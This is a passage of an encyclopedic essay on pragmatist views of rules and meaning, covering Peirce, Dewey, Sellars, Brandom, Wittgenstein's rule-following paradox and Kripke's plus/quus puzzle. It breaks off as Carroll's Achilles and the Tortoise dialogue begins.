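# Social practice before formal logic: the pragmatist account of rules and meaning

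## What it means to put social practice before logic

The pragmatist account of rules and meaning is a position in the philosophy of language and logic. Its defenders hold that people's shared practices, including how they correct one another, determine what a rule requires and what a word means. On this view, formal logic comes later, when logicians put into symbols inferences that people already treat as good. The position grew out of American pragmatism, which Charles Sanders Peirce founded in the 1870s and John Dewey carried into the twentieth century. Its most detailed modern version is the work of Robert Brandom, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh.

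Hardly anyone would object to inferring from "It is raining" that "The streets will be wet," but philosophers give two very different accounts of why the inference is good.

On the hidden-premise account, a speaker who says "It is raining, so the streets will be wet" has left out the premise "If it is raining, the streets will be wet." With that premise restored, the argument has the pattern "if P, then Q; P; so Q", which logicians call modus ponens. Every argument with this pattern is valid, meaning that its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. On this account, the inference therefore rests on a general law of logic, which applies to any subject, and on a fact about weather and roads that seemed too obvious to mention.

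On the practice account, the inference from "it is raining" to "the streets will be wet" needs no extra premise. People who are competent with the words "rain", "street" and "wet" treat it as a good inference. They make it themselves, let others make it, and object if someone concludes from the rain that the streets will be dry. The sentence "if it is raining, the streets will be wet" puts into words what they were already doing, and modus ponens is a rule logicians later wrote down to describe how people use such sentences.

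Both camps accept the inference and the "if" sentence, but they disagree about which depends on which. The hidden-premise account has an advantage when the inference fails. If the street has a roof over it, the unspoken premise was false and the law of logic still holds. A defender of the practice account has to say that an inference can be good in general and still lead to a false conclusion. But the practice account fits how people actually make the inference. A six-year-old can make it without having heard of modus ponens, and probably without thinking of any "if" sentence. Defenders of the hidden premise can fairly reply that nobody needs to have it in mind, since it is only what must be true for the reasoning to be correct. This reply shifts the argument from what people are thinking to what makes an inference correct.

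### Rules, rule-statements and two kinds of inference

A rule is a standard that sorts actions into correct and incorrect over an open-ended range of cases. A rule-statement is the words or formula that express it. Few English speakers could state the rule that makes "a big red ball" correct and "a red big ball" incorrect, but they follow it and correct foreigners who break it. One rule can also have many statements, in several languages. Knowing the statement does not guarantee knowing how to apply it, because people can read the same words in more than one way. Wittgenstein built what philosophers call the rule-following paradox on this fact.

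A person conforms to a rule by acting as it requires, but follows it only if they act that way because of the rule and are answerable to it. A toddler who pushes a bishop along a diagonal because she likes the look of the square conforms to a rule of chess without following it. A player follows the rule when he moves the bishop diagonally because that is how bishops move, and takes the piece back when an opponent points out a mistake. Pragmatists use "social practice" to mean a shared, learned way of acting in which participants correct one another, as chess players do.

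Inferences can also be formal or material. A formal inference is good because of its logical form, whatever its non-logical words mean. For example, "If it is snowing, the trains will be late; it is snowing; so the trains will be late" is valid because it has the form of modus ponens. It stays valid if "it is snowing" and "the trains will be late" are replaced throughout by other sentences. A material inference, such as "it is a cat, so it is a mammal", is good because of what its non-logical words mean. Replacing "mammal" with "reptile" makes the inference bad, although its form is the same.

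The rain example is a harder case than the cat. Nothing can be red without having a colour, so "it is red, so it has a colour" never leads from truth to falsehood, and it is valid by the definition above without being formally valid. But it can rain without the streets getting wet. A critic can say that someone raised in a town of covered arcades might know what "rain" and "street" mean without knowing that rain wets the streets in other towns. To count the inference as material, a pragmatist has to hold that a word's meaning includes much of what competent speakers expect of the thing, with no sharp line between knowing the language and knowing the world, a view many philosophers would reject.

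### The opposed picture: laws of truth and logical form

Gottlob Frege, the German mathematician whose *Begriffsschrift* (1879) founded modern formal logic, made the classic case against basing logic on anything people do. His essay "The Thought" (1918) separates the laws of truth, which logic studies, from the laws by which people come to take things as true, which psychology studies. The psychological laws cover mistakes and superstitions as well as sound reasoning. Whether something is true doesn't depend on whether anyone believes it, so no survey of beliefs can establish a law of logic. In the preface to his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), Frege imagined meeting beings whose laws of thought contradicted ours. A logician who thought logic described human thinking could only note that these beings think differently, but Frege said we would have found a new kind of madness.

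This picture is appealing because it explains how a whole community can reason badly and why a proof that convinces nobody may still be a proof. It also explains why logic applies so widely. If the laws of logic concern truth itself, they hold for arithmetic, weather and anything else one can make a true claim about, and anyone who aims at truth has reason to respect them.

The early Wittgenstein reached a related position by a different argument. In the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921) he treated a sentence as a picture of a possible state of affairs, and held that it can depict that state of affairs only because the two share a logical form. Everyday speech hides this form, much as clothing hides a body, but the form has to be there before anyone can say anything. Unlike Frege, who thought of logic as a body of very general truths, Wittgenstein held that its propositions are tautologies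 and give no information. He also held that nobody needs laws of inference to justify a step, since the structure of the propositions already shows whether one follows from the other. On this view the rain example is not an inference, because the *Tractatus* allows no step from the existence of one situation to that of an entirely different one. Wittgenstein called belief in a causal link between them superstition.

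Frege and the early Wittgenstein disagree about what logic is, but both hold that the correctness of an inference does not depend on what speakers accept or correct.

### From Peirce's habits to Brandom's reasons

Peirce was a formal logician who helped invent the modern notation for "all" and "some", but his account of reasoning began with habits. In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), he argued that a habit of mind, inborn or acquired, determines which conclusion a person draws from given premises. His example is a spinning copper disk that quickly comes to rest between the poles of a magnet. An observer concludes that any copper disk would do the same. The habit behind this inference can be put into words as "what is true of one piece of copper is true of another", which Peirce called a guiding principle. He added that this principle is much safer for copper than it would be for brass.

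Three years later, Peirce opened *On the Algebra of Logic* (1880) with an account of how logic arises, starting from the nerves, and gave its formulas only afterwards. An irritated nerve sets off one action after another until something removes the irritation. The action that removes it must occur every time, while the useless ones vary, so it becomes a habit. A belief is a habit of the highest kind, one that guides both what we do and what we imagine doing. In an inference, a belief-habit leads us from one judgment to another. Peirce now called this habit, when formulated as a proposition, the "leading principle".

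When someone first draws an inference, its leading principle "is not present to the mind". The person contemplates the premise and judges the conclusion true "by a sort of perception". The principle becomes a premise only later, when somebody criticises the inference and constructs a second argument to show that the first was valid.

Peirce illustrated this with a biblical example, the argument that Enoch was a man, so Enoch died. Its leading principle is that all men die, and adding this as a premise completes the argument. The completed argument has its own leading principle, an old Latin maxim that a mark of a mark is a mark of the thing itself. (Mortality is a mark of humanity, and humanity is a mark of Enoch, so mortality is a mark of Enoch.) Adding the maxim as a premise changes nothing, because drawing the conclusion still relies on the same maxim. Peirce took this as the way to recognise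 a logical principle, which, unlike "all men die", adds no fact that the premises lacked.

His view of the rain example falls between the two accounts. He agrees with the hidden-premise account that the spoken argument is incomplete, but he also agrees with the practice account that the habit comes before the sentence. He allows the incomplete argument a validity of its own, which he called "extralogical".

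Peirce was also a realist about logic, meaning that he thought the goodness of an inference does not depend on what anybody thinks of it. In 1877 he wrote that the question of validity is "purely one of fact and not of thinking". A habit of inference is good if it yields true conclusions from true premises, and a false conclusion would stay false even if nobody could resist believing it. Frege could have accepted this view. Peirce's 1880 account also has little social content, since the habits it describes belong to one nervous system and may even pass to its offspring. The 1877 essay does bring in the community, but to explain how beliefs become fixed. People who cling to their private opinions are unsettled to find that others disagree, so the problem becomes how to fix belief for everyone. One solution is for the state to enforce a doctrine. Peirce granted that this works far better than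 private stubbornness, but he preferred the method of science, whose results do not depend on what anyone would like to believe.

This realism later set him against Dewey. Peirce's pragmatist maxim was a rule for clarifying an idea by asking what practical effects its object could have. Hookway explains in *Normative Logic and Psychology* that Peirce came to want a defence of the maxim that used nothing from psychology, linguistics or history. Those disciplines depend on logic, so they cannot supply its foundations.

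Dewey looked for the origins of logic in experience that precedes reflective thought. In *Essays in Experimental Logic* (1916), he wrote that reflective thought "comes after something and out of something", and he described this earlier experience as social, affectional, technological and aesthetic. He gave the full theory in *Logic: The Theory of Inquiry* (1938). Drawing an inference, he observed, is something a particular organism does at a particular time. Robinson Crusoe saw a footprint one day and inferred that a stranger was about. But the fact that the footprint is evidence of a stranger has no date, and a valid inference has to come out the same for everyone who draws it. If two people reach different conclusions from the same evidence, at least one of them is wrong. The theory has to explain how an animal with its own desires and peculiarities comes to do anything that meets such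 a standard.

Dewey's answer was culture, and language above all. To talk with someone during a joint task, I have to see the task from their side as well as mine, and so I take up a standpoint that belongs to neither of us in particular. Words get their meaning in the same joint activity, from what Dewey called "conjoint community of functional use", without anyone having to agree on it explicitly. Even when a court rules on the meaning of a legal term, he argued, what people go on to do with the term finally settles what it means. Dewey's *Logic* contains no symbolic logic, but in the preface he denied that this was because he disliked symbols. He thought good symbols would have to wait for a theory of language that did not separate form from matter.

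This plausibly explains how people acquire a common standpoint. How they reach a correct one is less clear, since a whole community can share the same mistaken view. *Nagel's Lectures on Dewey's Logic*, a set of notes from a course the philosopher Ernest Nagel gave on the book, contains what is probably the best short answer available to Dewey. Logic describes which inquiries have succeeded and why, and that description then serves as a standard for later inquiries. Peirce would have asked what justifies using a record of past success as a standard.

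The later Wittgenstein gave up the picture of language in the *Tractatus*. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he explained the meaning of most words by their use and described following a rule as a practice. Pragmatists have claimed him ever since, though he never called himself one. In the notes published as *On Certainty*, he wrote that he was trying to say something that sounded like pragmatism, and he seemed unhappy with the resemblance.

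The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars introduced the rain example and the idea of material inference in his paper "Inference and Meaning" (1953). He also put the opposing view sharply. On that view, either the speaker is abbreviating a formally valid argument, or long experience has trained the speaker to expect wet streets when it rains, which only looks like inference. Sellars wanted a third possibility, in which the step is a genuine inference that answers to a rule, though not to a rule of formal logic. Brandom explains Sellars's central thought with a thermostat and a parrot. Both can respond reliably to the cold, and the parrot might even squawk the right word. Neither understands its response, because neither can use it in making claims and in giving and asking for reasons. On this view, inference differs from mere habit because the speaker can do other things with the conclusion,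 such as defend it, draw further consequences from it, or give it up when challenged.

Richard Rorty, in *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), took the social side furthest, explaining the authority of our claims to knowledge by what our society lets us say. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), his student Brandom built a systematic theory of norms on Sellars's idea. Brandom traces the idea back further than Peirce in "From German Idealism to American Pragmatism, and Back", the first lecture in *Analytic Pragmatism, Expressivism, and Modality* (2014).

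### Three readings of "practice comes first"

These philosophers mean different things when they put practice first, and much of the dispute over the pragmatist account comes from conflating three claims.

Explanatory priority is the claim that practice explains our grasp of logic. People could reason before there were logicians, and anyone who learns logic already reasons. Peirce's leading principles and Dewey's account of language support this claim. Frege could accept it, because it concerns how people come to know a logical law and leaves open what makes it a law. Similarly, children learn to count on their fingers, but the truth of arithmetic doesn't depend on fingers.

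Constitutive priority is the much stronger claim that practice makes rules what they are. Without people who use the word "rain" and correct each other's use of it, there would be no fact about what follows from saying that it is raining. Dewey's remark about the court is a claim of this kind. Peirce talked a great deal about habits, but he denied that practice makes arguments valid.

Authority priority gives practice the last word on what is correct, so that once a community agrees on a step there is no further standard by which the step could be wrong. Rorty comes closest to this. Dewey did not hold it about custom, at any rate. He thought ordinary meanings coarse and often inconsistent with one another, because a word that suits a church may mean something else in business or in law, and he held that in careful reasoning the way meanings fit together in a system takes precedence over cultural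 habit. (Science is a practice too, of course, so one could read him as moving the authority from one practice to a better one.)

An argument for one of these claims may not support the others. In chess, the constitutive claim is true, because human practice made the rules and there would be no such thing as checkmate without it. But the authority claim is false, because a roomful of experienced players can agree that a position is checkmate and be wrong if they have all overlooked the same knight. Refereeing shows the reverse. A football referee's decision may be final, so that the goal stands, even though the referee did not invent the rule about the ball crossing the line and has just misapplied it.

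Logic is a harder case than either game. People could have played chess by different rules, and some have. It is much less obvious that modus ponens would have been invalid if our ancestors had corrected one another differently. Realists raise this objection about necessity against the constitutive claim in particular.

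## Why stating a rule does not settle how to apply it

On the simplest view of what makes a rule what it is, the words are enough and practice plays no part. On this view, anyone who understands the order "add 2" can see that it requires 1002 after 1000. Wittgenstein attacked this view in the *Philosophical Investigations* with a story about a pupil. In 1982 the American philosopher Saul Kripke turned the attack into a puzzle about addition, and philosophers still disagree about how to answer it.

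### A pupil who adds two

A pupil has learned to write out the natural numbers. His teacher then trains him to write other series when given orders of the form "+n", so that he writes the natural numbers for "+1" and the even numbers for "+2". They practise up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue the "+2" series past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012.

The teacher tells the pupil to look at what he has done, but he sees nothing wrong with it. When she points to how he began the series, he replies that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples would not help, because he agrees with all of them. He naturally understands the order "add 2" as we would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000 ..." Wittgenstein compares him to someone who reacts to a pointing hand by looking along the line from fingertip to wrist.

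Every number the pupil wrote up to 1000 fits his rule as well as the teacher's, so he has overlooked nothing in the examples. If she had trained pupils up to 5000, one might still have gone astray at 5002. Finitely many examples always fit more than one rule, which philosophers call underdetermination. Most people will accept this about examples but expect the wording of the order to settle which rule is meant.

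The teacher will want to say that she meant him to write 1002. Wittgenstein asks whether she also meant him to write 1868 after 1866, and 100036 after 100034. She can't have thought of every such step. She may say that she meant him to write the next number but one after every number, and that all the steps follow from this. But she and the pupil disagree about what follows from that sentence. She may also say that she knew all along that 1002 came next. Wittgenstein grants this, but takes it to mean that if anyone had asked her, she would have said 1002. This can be true even if she never thought about 1002, just as it can be true that she would have jumped in after a man if he had fallen into the water, even if she never thought about doing so.

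Someone might reply that the formula determines the steps. Wittgenstein describes two ordinary uses for this remark. It can mean that people are trained so that they all write the same number at the same point when they hear "add 3". It can also distinguish formulas like y = x², which give one value of y for each value of x, from formulas like y ≠ x², which don't. In both uses, the formula determines the steps for people who already know how to work with it. When someone uses an unfamiliar sign, such as "x!2", we have to ask whether they mean x² or 2x, and the answer depends on such things as how they always use the sign and how they learned it.

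### Why an interpretation cannot fix the rule

Explaining the order "add 2" does not settle how to apply it, because each explanation is another statement of a rule, which the pupil can take in the same unexpected way. If the teacher replaces "add 2" with "write the next number but one", the pupil can go on as before by taking "next but one" beyond 1000 as we take "next but three". If she tells him to move two places along a number line, he has to know what counts as a place beyond 1000. If she draws a chart with arrows, he has to know how to read it.

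Wittgenstein recommends using the word "interpretation" only for replacing one expression of a rule with another. Such an interpretation "hangs in the air along with what it interprets", because somebody still has to apply the new expression. Private aids do not remove this need. If the teacher hears an inner voice that says "1002", she still has to know how to obey it, and the voice could guide her wrongly.

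In §201 Wittgenstein draws the conclusion that Kripke made famous. If any action can be interpreted as according with a rule, it can also be interpreted as conflicting with it. For example, writing 1002 accords with "+2" on the teacher's interpretation but conflicts with it on the pupil's. If this were true of every action, there would be neither accord nor conflict, and so no rules.

### Kripke's version: plus and quus

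Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* sets out Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke". Kripke did not endorse the argument, and he doubted that Wittgenstein would have approved of all his formulations.

Imagine an adult, Jones, who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. (Every real person has some such limit, because nobody has done more than finitely many sums.) She now meets 68 + 57 for the first time and answers 125. A sceptic tells her she should have said 5. According to him, she has always used "+" for a different function, which Kripke calls quus and writes as ⊕:

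x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Jones can check this against her record. She once answered 22 to 12 + 10. Both numbers are below 57, so plus and quus both give 22. They also agree on 55 + 55 and on every other sum she has ever done. In 68 + 57, neither number is below 57, so the second line of the definition applies and 68 ⊕ 57 is 5. If "+" meant quus all along, and Jones wants to keep using the sign the same way, she has to answer 5.

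The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two senses of "correct". The sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. But 125 is the correct answer to the written question "68 + 57 = ?" only if "+" stands for addition, and he challenges whether it does. Jones can't answer him by checking her working, because he already grants her a perfect memory and faultless arithmetic. He also allows her to cite any fact about her behaviour or her mind. He even agrees that his hypothesis is wild and no doubt false, but if it is false, some fact must make it false, and he asks her to say which fact that is.

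Jones will probably say that she is applying the same function as before. Kripke considers this reply in a passage quoted in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, and asks who is to say what function that was, since he had given himself only finitely many examples. The sceptic asks about the past because someone who doubted what her own words mean now couldn't hold the conversation. But if no fact ever fixed what Jones meant, no fact fixes what she means today. The puzzle also arises outside arithmetic. Kripke invents the word "tabair", which applies to tables everywhere except at the base of the Eiffel Tower, where it applies to chairs. Someone who has never been to Paris may find it hard to say what makes it true that she never meant tabair by "table".

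Kripke sets two conditions on an answer. First, the fact that Jones cites must make it true that she meant plus and not quus, so it must fix the right answer for every pair of numbers, including pairs she will never encounter. Alexander Miller and Olivia Sultanescu, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), call this the extensionality condition. Second, the fact must show why Jones is justified in answering 125. This is the normativity condition, and philosophers disagree about how much it requires. Some think the fact must place Jones under an obligation. Reiland (2024), in *Rule‐Following II*, instead stresses that the fact must guide Jones in using the sign and make her use of it reasonable from her own point of view.

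### Seven candidate facts

Jones may say that she learned a procedure and never relied on examples alone. To add x and y, she counts out x marbles into one heap and y marbles into another, pushes the heaps together and counts the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" she meant "quount". To quount is to count in the ordinary way, except that the result is 5 for any heap made by joining two heaps, at least one of which held 57 or more marbles. Jones has never made such a heap, so her past use of "count" fits both meanings. This is the regress of interpretations again, and no further instruction can stop it, because every instruction is itself a rule-statement.

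**Dispositions.** What Jones *would* say looks more promising. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and Jones was disposed to answer 125 to 68 + 57 even before anyone asked her. This rules out the original quus hypothesis, but the sceptic can find another, because Jones's dispositions are also limited. In *Rule Following*, Yamada (2010) imagines numerals printed in 10-point type along 4,000 miles of the Great Wall of China. Nobody is disposed to add numbers like these. So the sceptic defines a function called skaddition, which gives the sum of any numbers small enough for Jones to be disposed to add, and 5 for all others. The finitude problem is that everything Jones would ever say fits skaddition as well as addition.

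The dispositional account also has trouble with error. If Smith always forgets to carry, he will answer 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that he means addition and gets it wrong. But if he means whatever function matches his dispositions, he means addition without carrying, and 28 is the right answer. We could discount such answers as mistakes only if we already knew which function he meant. Kripke adds that dispositions concern what a speaker will say, while meaning concerns what the speaker should say. He thought almost all the objections to the dispositional account came down to this one.

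Comparing Jones to an adding machine with all the answers built in does not settle how to apply the rule, because real machines, like Jones, are finite and make errors. A calculator with eight digits can't display the sum of 99,999,999 and 1, and a worn contact may make it show 6 for 2 + 2. To call this a malfunction, we have to know what function the machine is supposed to compute. In §193 Wittgenstein explains why machines can still seem to solve the problem. When we say that a machine's movements are in it from the start, we forget that its parts might bend, break or melt. We are using the machine, or a drawing of it, as a symbol for one particular way of moving. This ideal machine is another statement of the rule, and people have to learn to derive the movements from it, as they have to learn to apply a formula.

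Appealing to simplicity does not answer the sceptic. Addition seems a better hypothesis than quus about what Jones meant, because its definition needs one clause rather than two. But simplicity is a reason for choosing between hypotheses about some fact, and the sceptic denies that there is a fact about what Jones meant. Jones also doesn't seem to be guessing, since she knows that 125 fits what she meant without inferring it from her past sums.

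In 1983 the American philosopher David Lewis proposed a version that answers the sceptic's denial. He held that some properties are more natural than others, because the things that have them are really alike. On his view, a speaker means whatever the best theory of her would assign to her words, and a theory is better if the meanings it assigns are more natural. Quaddition is "worse by a disjunction", so Jones means addition. The philosopher Paul Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness can cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Another objection is that facts about naturalness can't guide Jones, who has no access to them. Reiland thinks this objection is right about the meanings of words but doesn't apply to the content of thoughts, which was Lewis's main target. A person can represent something as a table without performing an intentional action, so nothing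 has to guide her. Simplicity therefore fails as Jones might have used it, but Lewis's version may still explain why she thinks about tables and not tabairs.

Meaning addition might be an inner experience with its own feel, which Jones knows by introspection. Kripke answers that nobody finds such an experience, and that even if they did, it would not show them what to do in new cases. The pupil could feel everything the teacher feels and still write 1004. Wittgenstein considers a learner who says "Now I know how to go on", perhaps with a feeling of relief. We judge whether he was right to say it by what he goes on to do.

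**A grasped abstract object.** Frege would have said that "+" has a sense, an abstract object that exists whatever anyone thinks and settles the answer for every pair of numbers. If Jones has grasped that sense, the extensionality condition is met. But quaddition is also a mathematical function with an answer for every pair of numbers, and the sceptic asks what connects Jones's finite mind with one function and not the other. If she cites an instruction, disposition or experience, she returns to a candidate that has already failed. Wittgenstein imagines the rule as rails running invisibly to infinity and asks how it would help if they were really there; Jones would still have to be on the right rails.

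**An irreducible state of meaning.** Finally, meaning addition by "+" might be a distinct kind of state that doesn't consist in anything else. Kripke calls this suggestion desperate but admits that it may be irrefutable. The state belongs to a finite mind but has to cover infinitely many sums that Jones never considered. Jones is also supposed to know that she is in this state, although it has no distinctive feel. These difficulties make the state mysterious, but they don't show that it can't exist.

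### Idealised dispositions

Defenders of dispositions usually reply that Kripke attacked too crude a version, and that meaning depends on how Jones would answer in ideal conditions. Kripke anticipated this reply and argued that it leads to a dilemma. The defender can describe the ideal conditions without mentioning meaning, by giving Jones a much bigger brain and a much longer life. Then nobody knows what she would say, since she might go insane or start to follow a rule like quus. Or the defender can describe the ideal conditions as those in which Jones can carry out her intention to add. She will then give the sum, but the sceptic was asking what makes her intention an intention to add.

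Simon Blackburn answered that ordinary dispositions cover infinitely many cases without any mystery. A glass that will never leave the Earth would still break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri. Similarly, Jones would give the sum of enormous numbers if she could exercise her present dispositions on them. Boghossian objects that the glass on Alpha Centauri is still an ordinary glass, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe for some of those sums. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, and nobody concludes from this that she has the potential to be world champion. This objection seems right, and it counts against any account that relies on what Jones would do with an enlarged brain.

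In 2020 Jared Warren tried to do without one. In his account, complex dispositions are built from simple ones, as when a schoolchild who can add single digits and carry works through a long sum a column at a time. If this works, the finitude problem becomes part of the error problem, because the remaining task is to separate Jones's proper responses from her slips. Warren counts as proper the responses she gives in normal situations, when she isn't drunk, exhausted or exposed to mind-altering chemicals in the air. The disposition also has to be stable, so that she gets the same answer when she checks it.

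In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Miller and Sultanescu object that a sober Jones who always gives the sum might mean some function like quus and be wrong every time. They don't see how a description of normal situations could exclude all such functions without saying that Jones means addition. Warren could reply that meaning addition consists in having this disposition, whatever else logic allows. In the encyclopedia's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, they answer that the dispositionalist still has to explain why the description picks out addition in particular. Andrea Guardo asks why Jones's sober dispositions should fix what she means, rather than all her dispositions, including those to make slips. A dispositionalist can rightly say that we go by sober performance when we decide what people mean. But this relies on people's existing practice of telling slips from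 competence, and a purely dispositional account was supposed to explain that distinction.

Yamada defends the dispositional account of rule-following but concedes that nobody can follow the rule for addition when the numerals are as long as the Great Wall. He says that we follow it only for fairly small numbers, and that a person can understand a rule without being able to follow it in every instance.

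Yamada denies that people who follow a rule must be disposed to conform to it. A woman who follows the rule to take a pill every six hours may take one every five hours because her watch runs fast. In a first sketch that he calls inadequate, Yamada proposes that someone follows the rule "if C, do A" if they would do A whenever it seemed to them that C. The sketch allows for mistakes, since things can seem other than they are. It explains the woman's mistake better than that of Smith, who sees 19 + 19 clearly and still writes 28.

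### Whether meaning prescribes anything

Kripke assumes that meaning prescribes something when he objects that how Jones is disposed to answer doesn't settle how Jones *should* answer. Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss are among the philosophers who reject this assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they accept that words have conditions of correct application, but deny that meaning is normative in any stronger sense. If "blue" means blue, it applies correctly to an American postbox and not to a ripe tomato. This separates correct uses of the word from incorrect ones, but doesn't yet require anyone to do anything. Suppose a woman tells a child, as a joke, that the postbox is red. What she says is false, but she means the same by "red" as everyone else. If she ought to have said "blue", the reason may be that people should tell children the truth,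 which is an ethical requirement and not part of what the word means.

Yamada similarly argues that a person following any rule can succeed or fail at it, but that this doesn't mean anybody ought to succeed. An SS officer who follows the rule to kill any Jew in sight is not justified in conforming to it. If he fails to shoot, he has broken the rule, but breaking it need not be bad in any sense. Yamada also distinguishes a rule from a person's state of following it. Jones's dispositions might make it true that she follows the rule for addition without making it true that the rule requires 125. In the same way, the facts that make someone believe that the number of stars is odd don't make the number odd.

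Others defend the idea that meaning is normative, at least in a modest form. Daniel Whiting holds that a word's meaning gives us permission to apply it correctly and an obligation not to apply it incorrectly, and that other considerations can override both. He could say that the obligation was overridden in the joke about the postbox. A weaker view makes the "ought" conditional, so that Jones should say 125 if she wants to use "+" as she did before. According to Miller and Sultanescu's *Notes*, Kripke said in a 2021 seminar they attended that he had only ever meant this conditional "ought". If so, much of the dispute has been about a claim he didn't make, since someone who denies that meaning imposes obligations can accept that anyone who wants to keep using a word in the same way has to do so.

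Dropping the obligations doesn't solve all of the dispositionalist's problems. Even if nobody is obliged to give correct answers, skaddition and Smith's 28 still raise the question of which answers are correct. Reiland argues that the demand for guidance also remains. A disposition determines what Jones will say but doesn't guide her in saying it, so dispositions can't explain how people use language intentionally.

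Hannah Ginsborg tries to fill this gap by adding an attitude to the disposition. On her account, Jones is disposed to say 125 and also takes her answer to be appropriate, without first grasping a rule that makes it so. This attitude distinguishes Jones from a calculator. But the pattern of answers Jones finds appropriate still seems to fit more than one function, so the finitude problem remains.

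### Meaning as an irreducible fact

Non-reductionists hold that no one can explain what a person means in terms that leave out meaning and understanding. They point out that most of the candidate facts the sceptic considers are described in those terms. Colin McGinn accused Kripke of assuming without defence that talk of meaning must be reducible to talk of something else. Another critic, Warren Goldfarb, thought Kripke's conception of the facts was basically physicalist. For a non-reductionist, the fact that Jones meant addition is enough to refute the sceptic.

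The sceptic said that Jones could cite any fact at all, so he needs an argument to rule this one out, even if citing it can sound like a refusal to answer. Boghossian thinks Kripke never gave such an argument, which would have to show that something is wrong with irreducible facts about meaning beyond their being hard to explain. Boghossian also uses the finitude problem to support non-reductionism. If all the other facts about Jones leave open whether she means addition or skaddition, and she does mean one of them, then what she means must be a further fact. He finds non-reductionism plausible for the contents of thoughts but not for the meanings of words.

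Guidance is a harder problem for the non-reductionist. The following three claims all seem true, but they can't all be:

- Jones's state of meaning addition guides her when she uses "+".
- A state of meaning can be interpreted in more than one way.
- Nothing that can be interpreted in more than one way can guide anyone.

The obvious claim for a non-reductionist to give up is that a state of meaning is open to interpretation. Kripke thought that any finite state could be interpreted as fitting a different rule, one that matches the intended rule in past cases but diverges in new ones. The non-reductionist therefore has to explain why a state of meaning can't be interpreted this way, and calling the state irreducible doesn't explain it. Boghossian has also argued that being guided by a rule requires an inference from the rule to the case at hand, which leads to a regress if inference itself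 involves following a rule.

### Grasping a rule without interpreting it

Wittgenstein seems to have rejected the claim that understanding always requires interpretation. Kripke builds his reading on the opening of §201, where the paradox appears. In the next paragraph, Wittgenstein says there is a misunderstanding here, shown by how we give one interpretation after another, as if each satisfied us until we thought of another behind it. He concludes that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an *interpretation*". We show this grasp in actual cases, in what we call obeying the rule and going against it.

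On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein accepts the sceptic's argument and then appeals to agreement within a community to explain how we can still talk about meaning. Patricia Werhane criticises this as a "truncated reading of 201". John McDowell makes the fullest case for the alternative reading. He argues that the paradox depends on treating whatever is in a person's mind as a sign that does not separate correct from incorrect applications until someone interprets it. Without this assumption, the regress of interpretations never starts. Barry Stroud thinks the sceptic's demand cannot be met. The sceptic wants facts that a person could recognise without already speaking a language, and rules for what to say given those facts. But anyone who needed such rules to start speaking would be unable to apply them.

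Wittgenstein says that if someone asks how I know how to continue a pattern, my reasons soon give out, and then I act without reasons. When I have run out of justifications, I have "reached bedrock", and I am inclined to say that this is simply what I do. He also says that he obeys the rule "blindly", though not carelessly or at random. The teacher who writes 1002 after 1000 isn't choosing between possible interpretations, because no doubt has come up.

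This is a more convincing reading of Wittgenstein than Kripke's, since Wittgenstein explicitly attributes the paradox to a misunderstanding (§201). It also explains how anyone can follow a rule without setting off the regress. But the pupil writes 1004 as blindly as his teacher writes 1002, so acting without interpreting can't be what makes her right and him wrong. McDowell would say that the question of what does make her right has no answer if we ask it from outside every practice of using numbers, and that we should stop feeling that it needs one. Miller and Sultanescu disagree in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They think one can ask what makes standards of correctness possible without assuming that all understanding is interpretation. This seems fair, so Kripke's question may be a good one even if he misread Wittgenstein.

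### From rule-statements to practice

Whichever reading is right, the words of a rule don't settle how to apply it, and adding more words doesn't settle it either. To use a rule-statement, people must already be able to apply it, and that ability can't consist entirely in knowing further rule-statements.

Wittgenstein says that a person goes by a signpost only in so far as there is a regular use of signposts, a custom. In §202 he concludes that following a rule is a practice and that nobody can follow one "privately", because otherwise thinking one was following a rule would be the same as following it. Many readers have taken this to mean that rules need a community.

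The regress shows that people need some way of acting that isn't an interpretation. It doesn't show that following a rule requires a community, because a solitary person might have such a way of acting. In §199 Wittgenstein denies that there could have been only one occasion on which someone followed a rule, but this doesn't rule out a person born alone on an island who keeps a tally of the days every morning. Several of the best replies to the sceptic also concern individuals. Warren's dispositions belong to a single speaker, and so do the irreducible thoughts that Boghossian defends.

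Adding more people does not help either. All the people who have ever lived have done only finitely many sums. The sceptic can define a function that gives the sum for any numbers small enough for somebody to add, and 5 for all others, and all of humanity's arithmetic will fit that function as well as it fits addition. The British philosopher Crispin Wright (1984) similarly concluded that, when it comes to objective meaning, a community ultimately does no better than someone who tries to have a private language. If other people make a difference to what a rule requires, the difference would have to come from how they treat one another's answers rather than from the extra examples they supply, as when the teacher tells the pupil that 1004 is wrong.

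## Why rules of inference presuppose the ability to infer

Applying a general rule to a particular case often looks like a small piece of reasoning. Under the rule "add 2", the teacher should add two to whatever number she has just written. She has just written 1000, so she should write 1002. If the rule is itself a rule of reasoning, applying it seems to require the very ability the rule was supposed to provide. Lewis Carroll, the Oxford mathematician who wrote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, wrote a comic dialogue about this difficulty in 1895.

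### Achilles and the Tortoise

Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, gives his characters an argument from Euclid's first proposition, which shows how to construct a triangle with three equal sides:

(A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

(B) These two sides of the triangle are equal to the same thing.

(Z) These two sides of the triangle are equal to each other.

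The Tortoise accepts A and B, but he doesn't yet accept that Z must be true if they are. He challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to accept one more sentence:

(C) If A and B are true, then Z is true.

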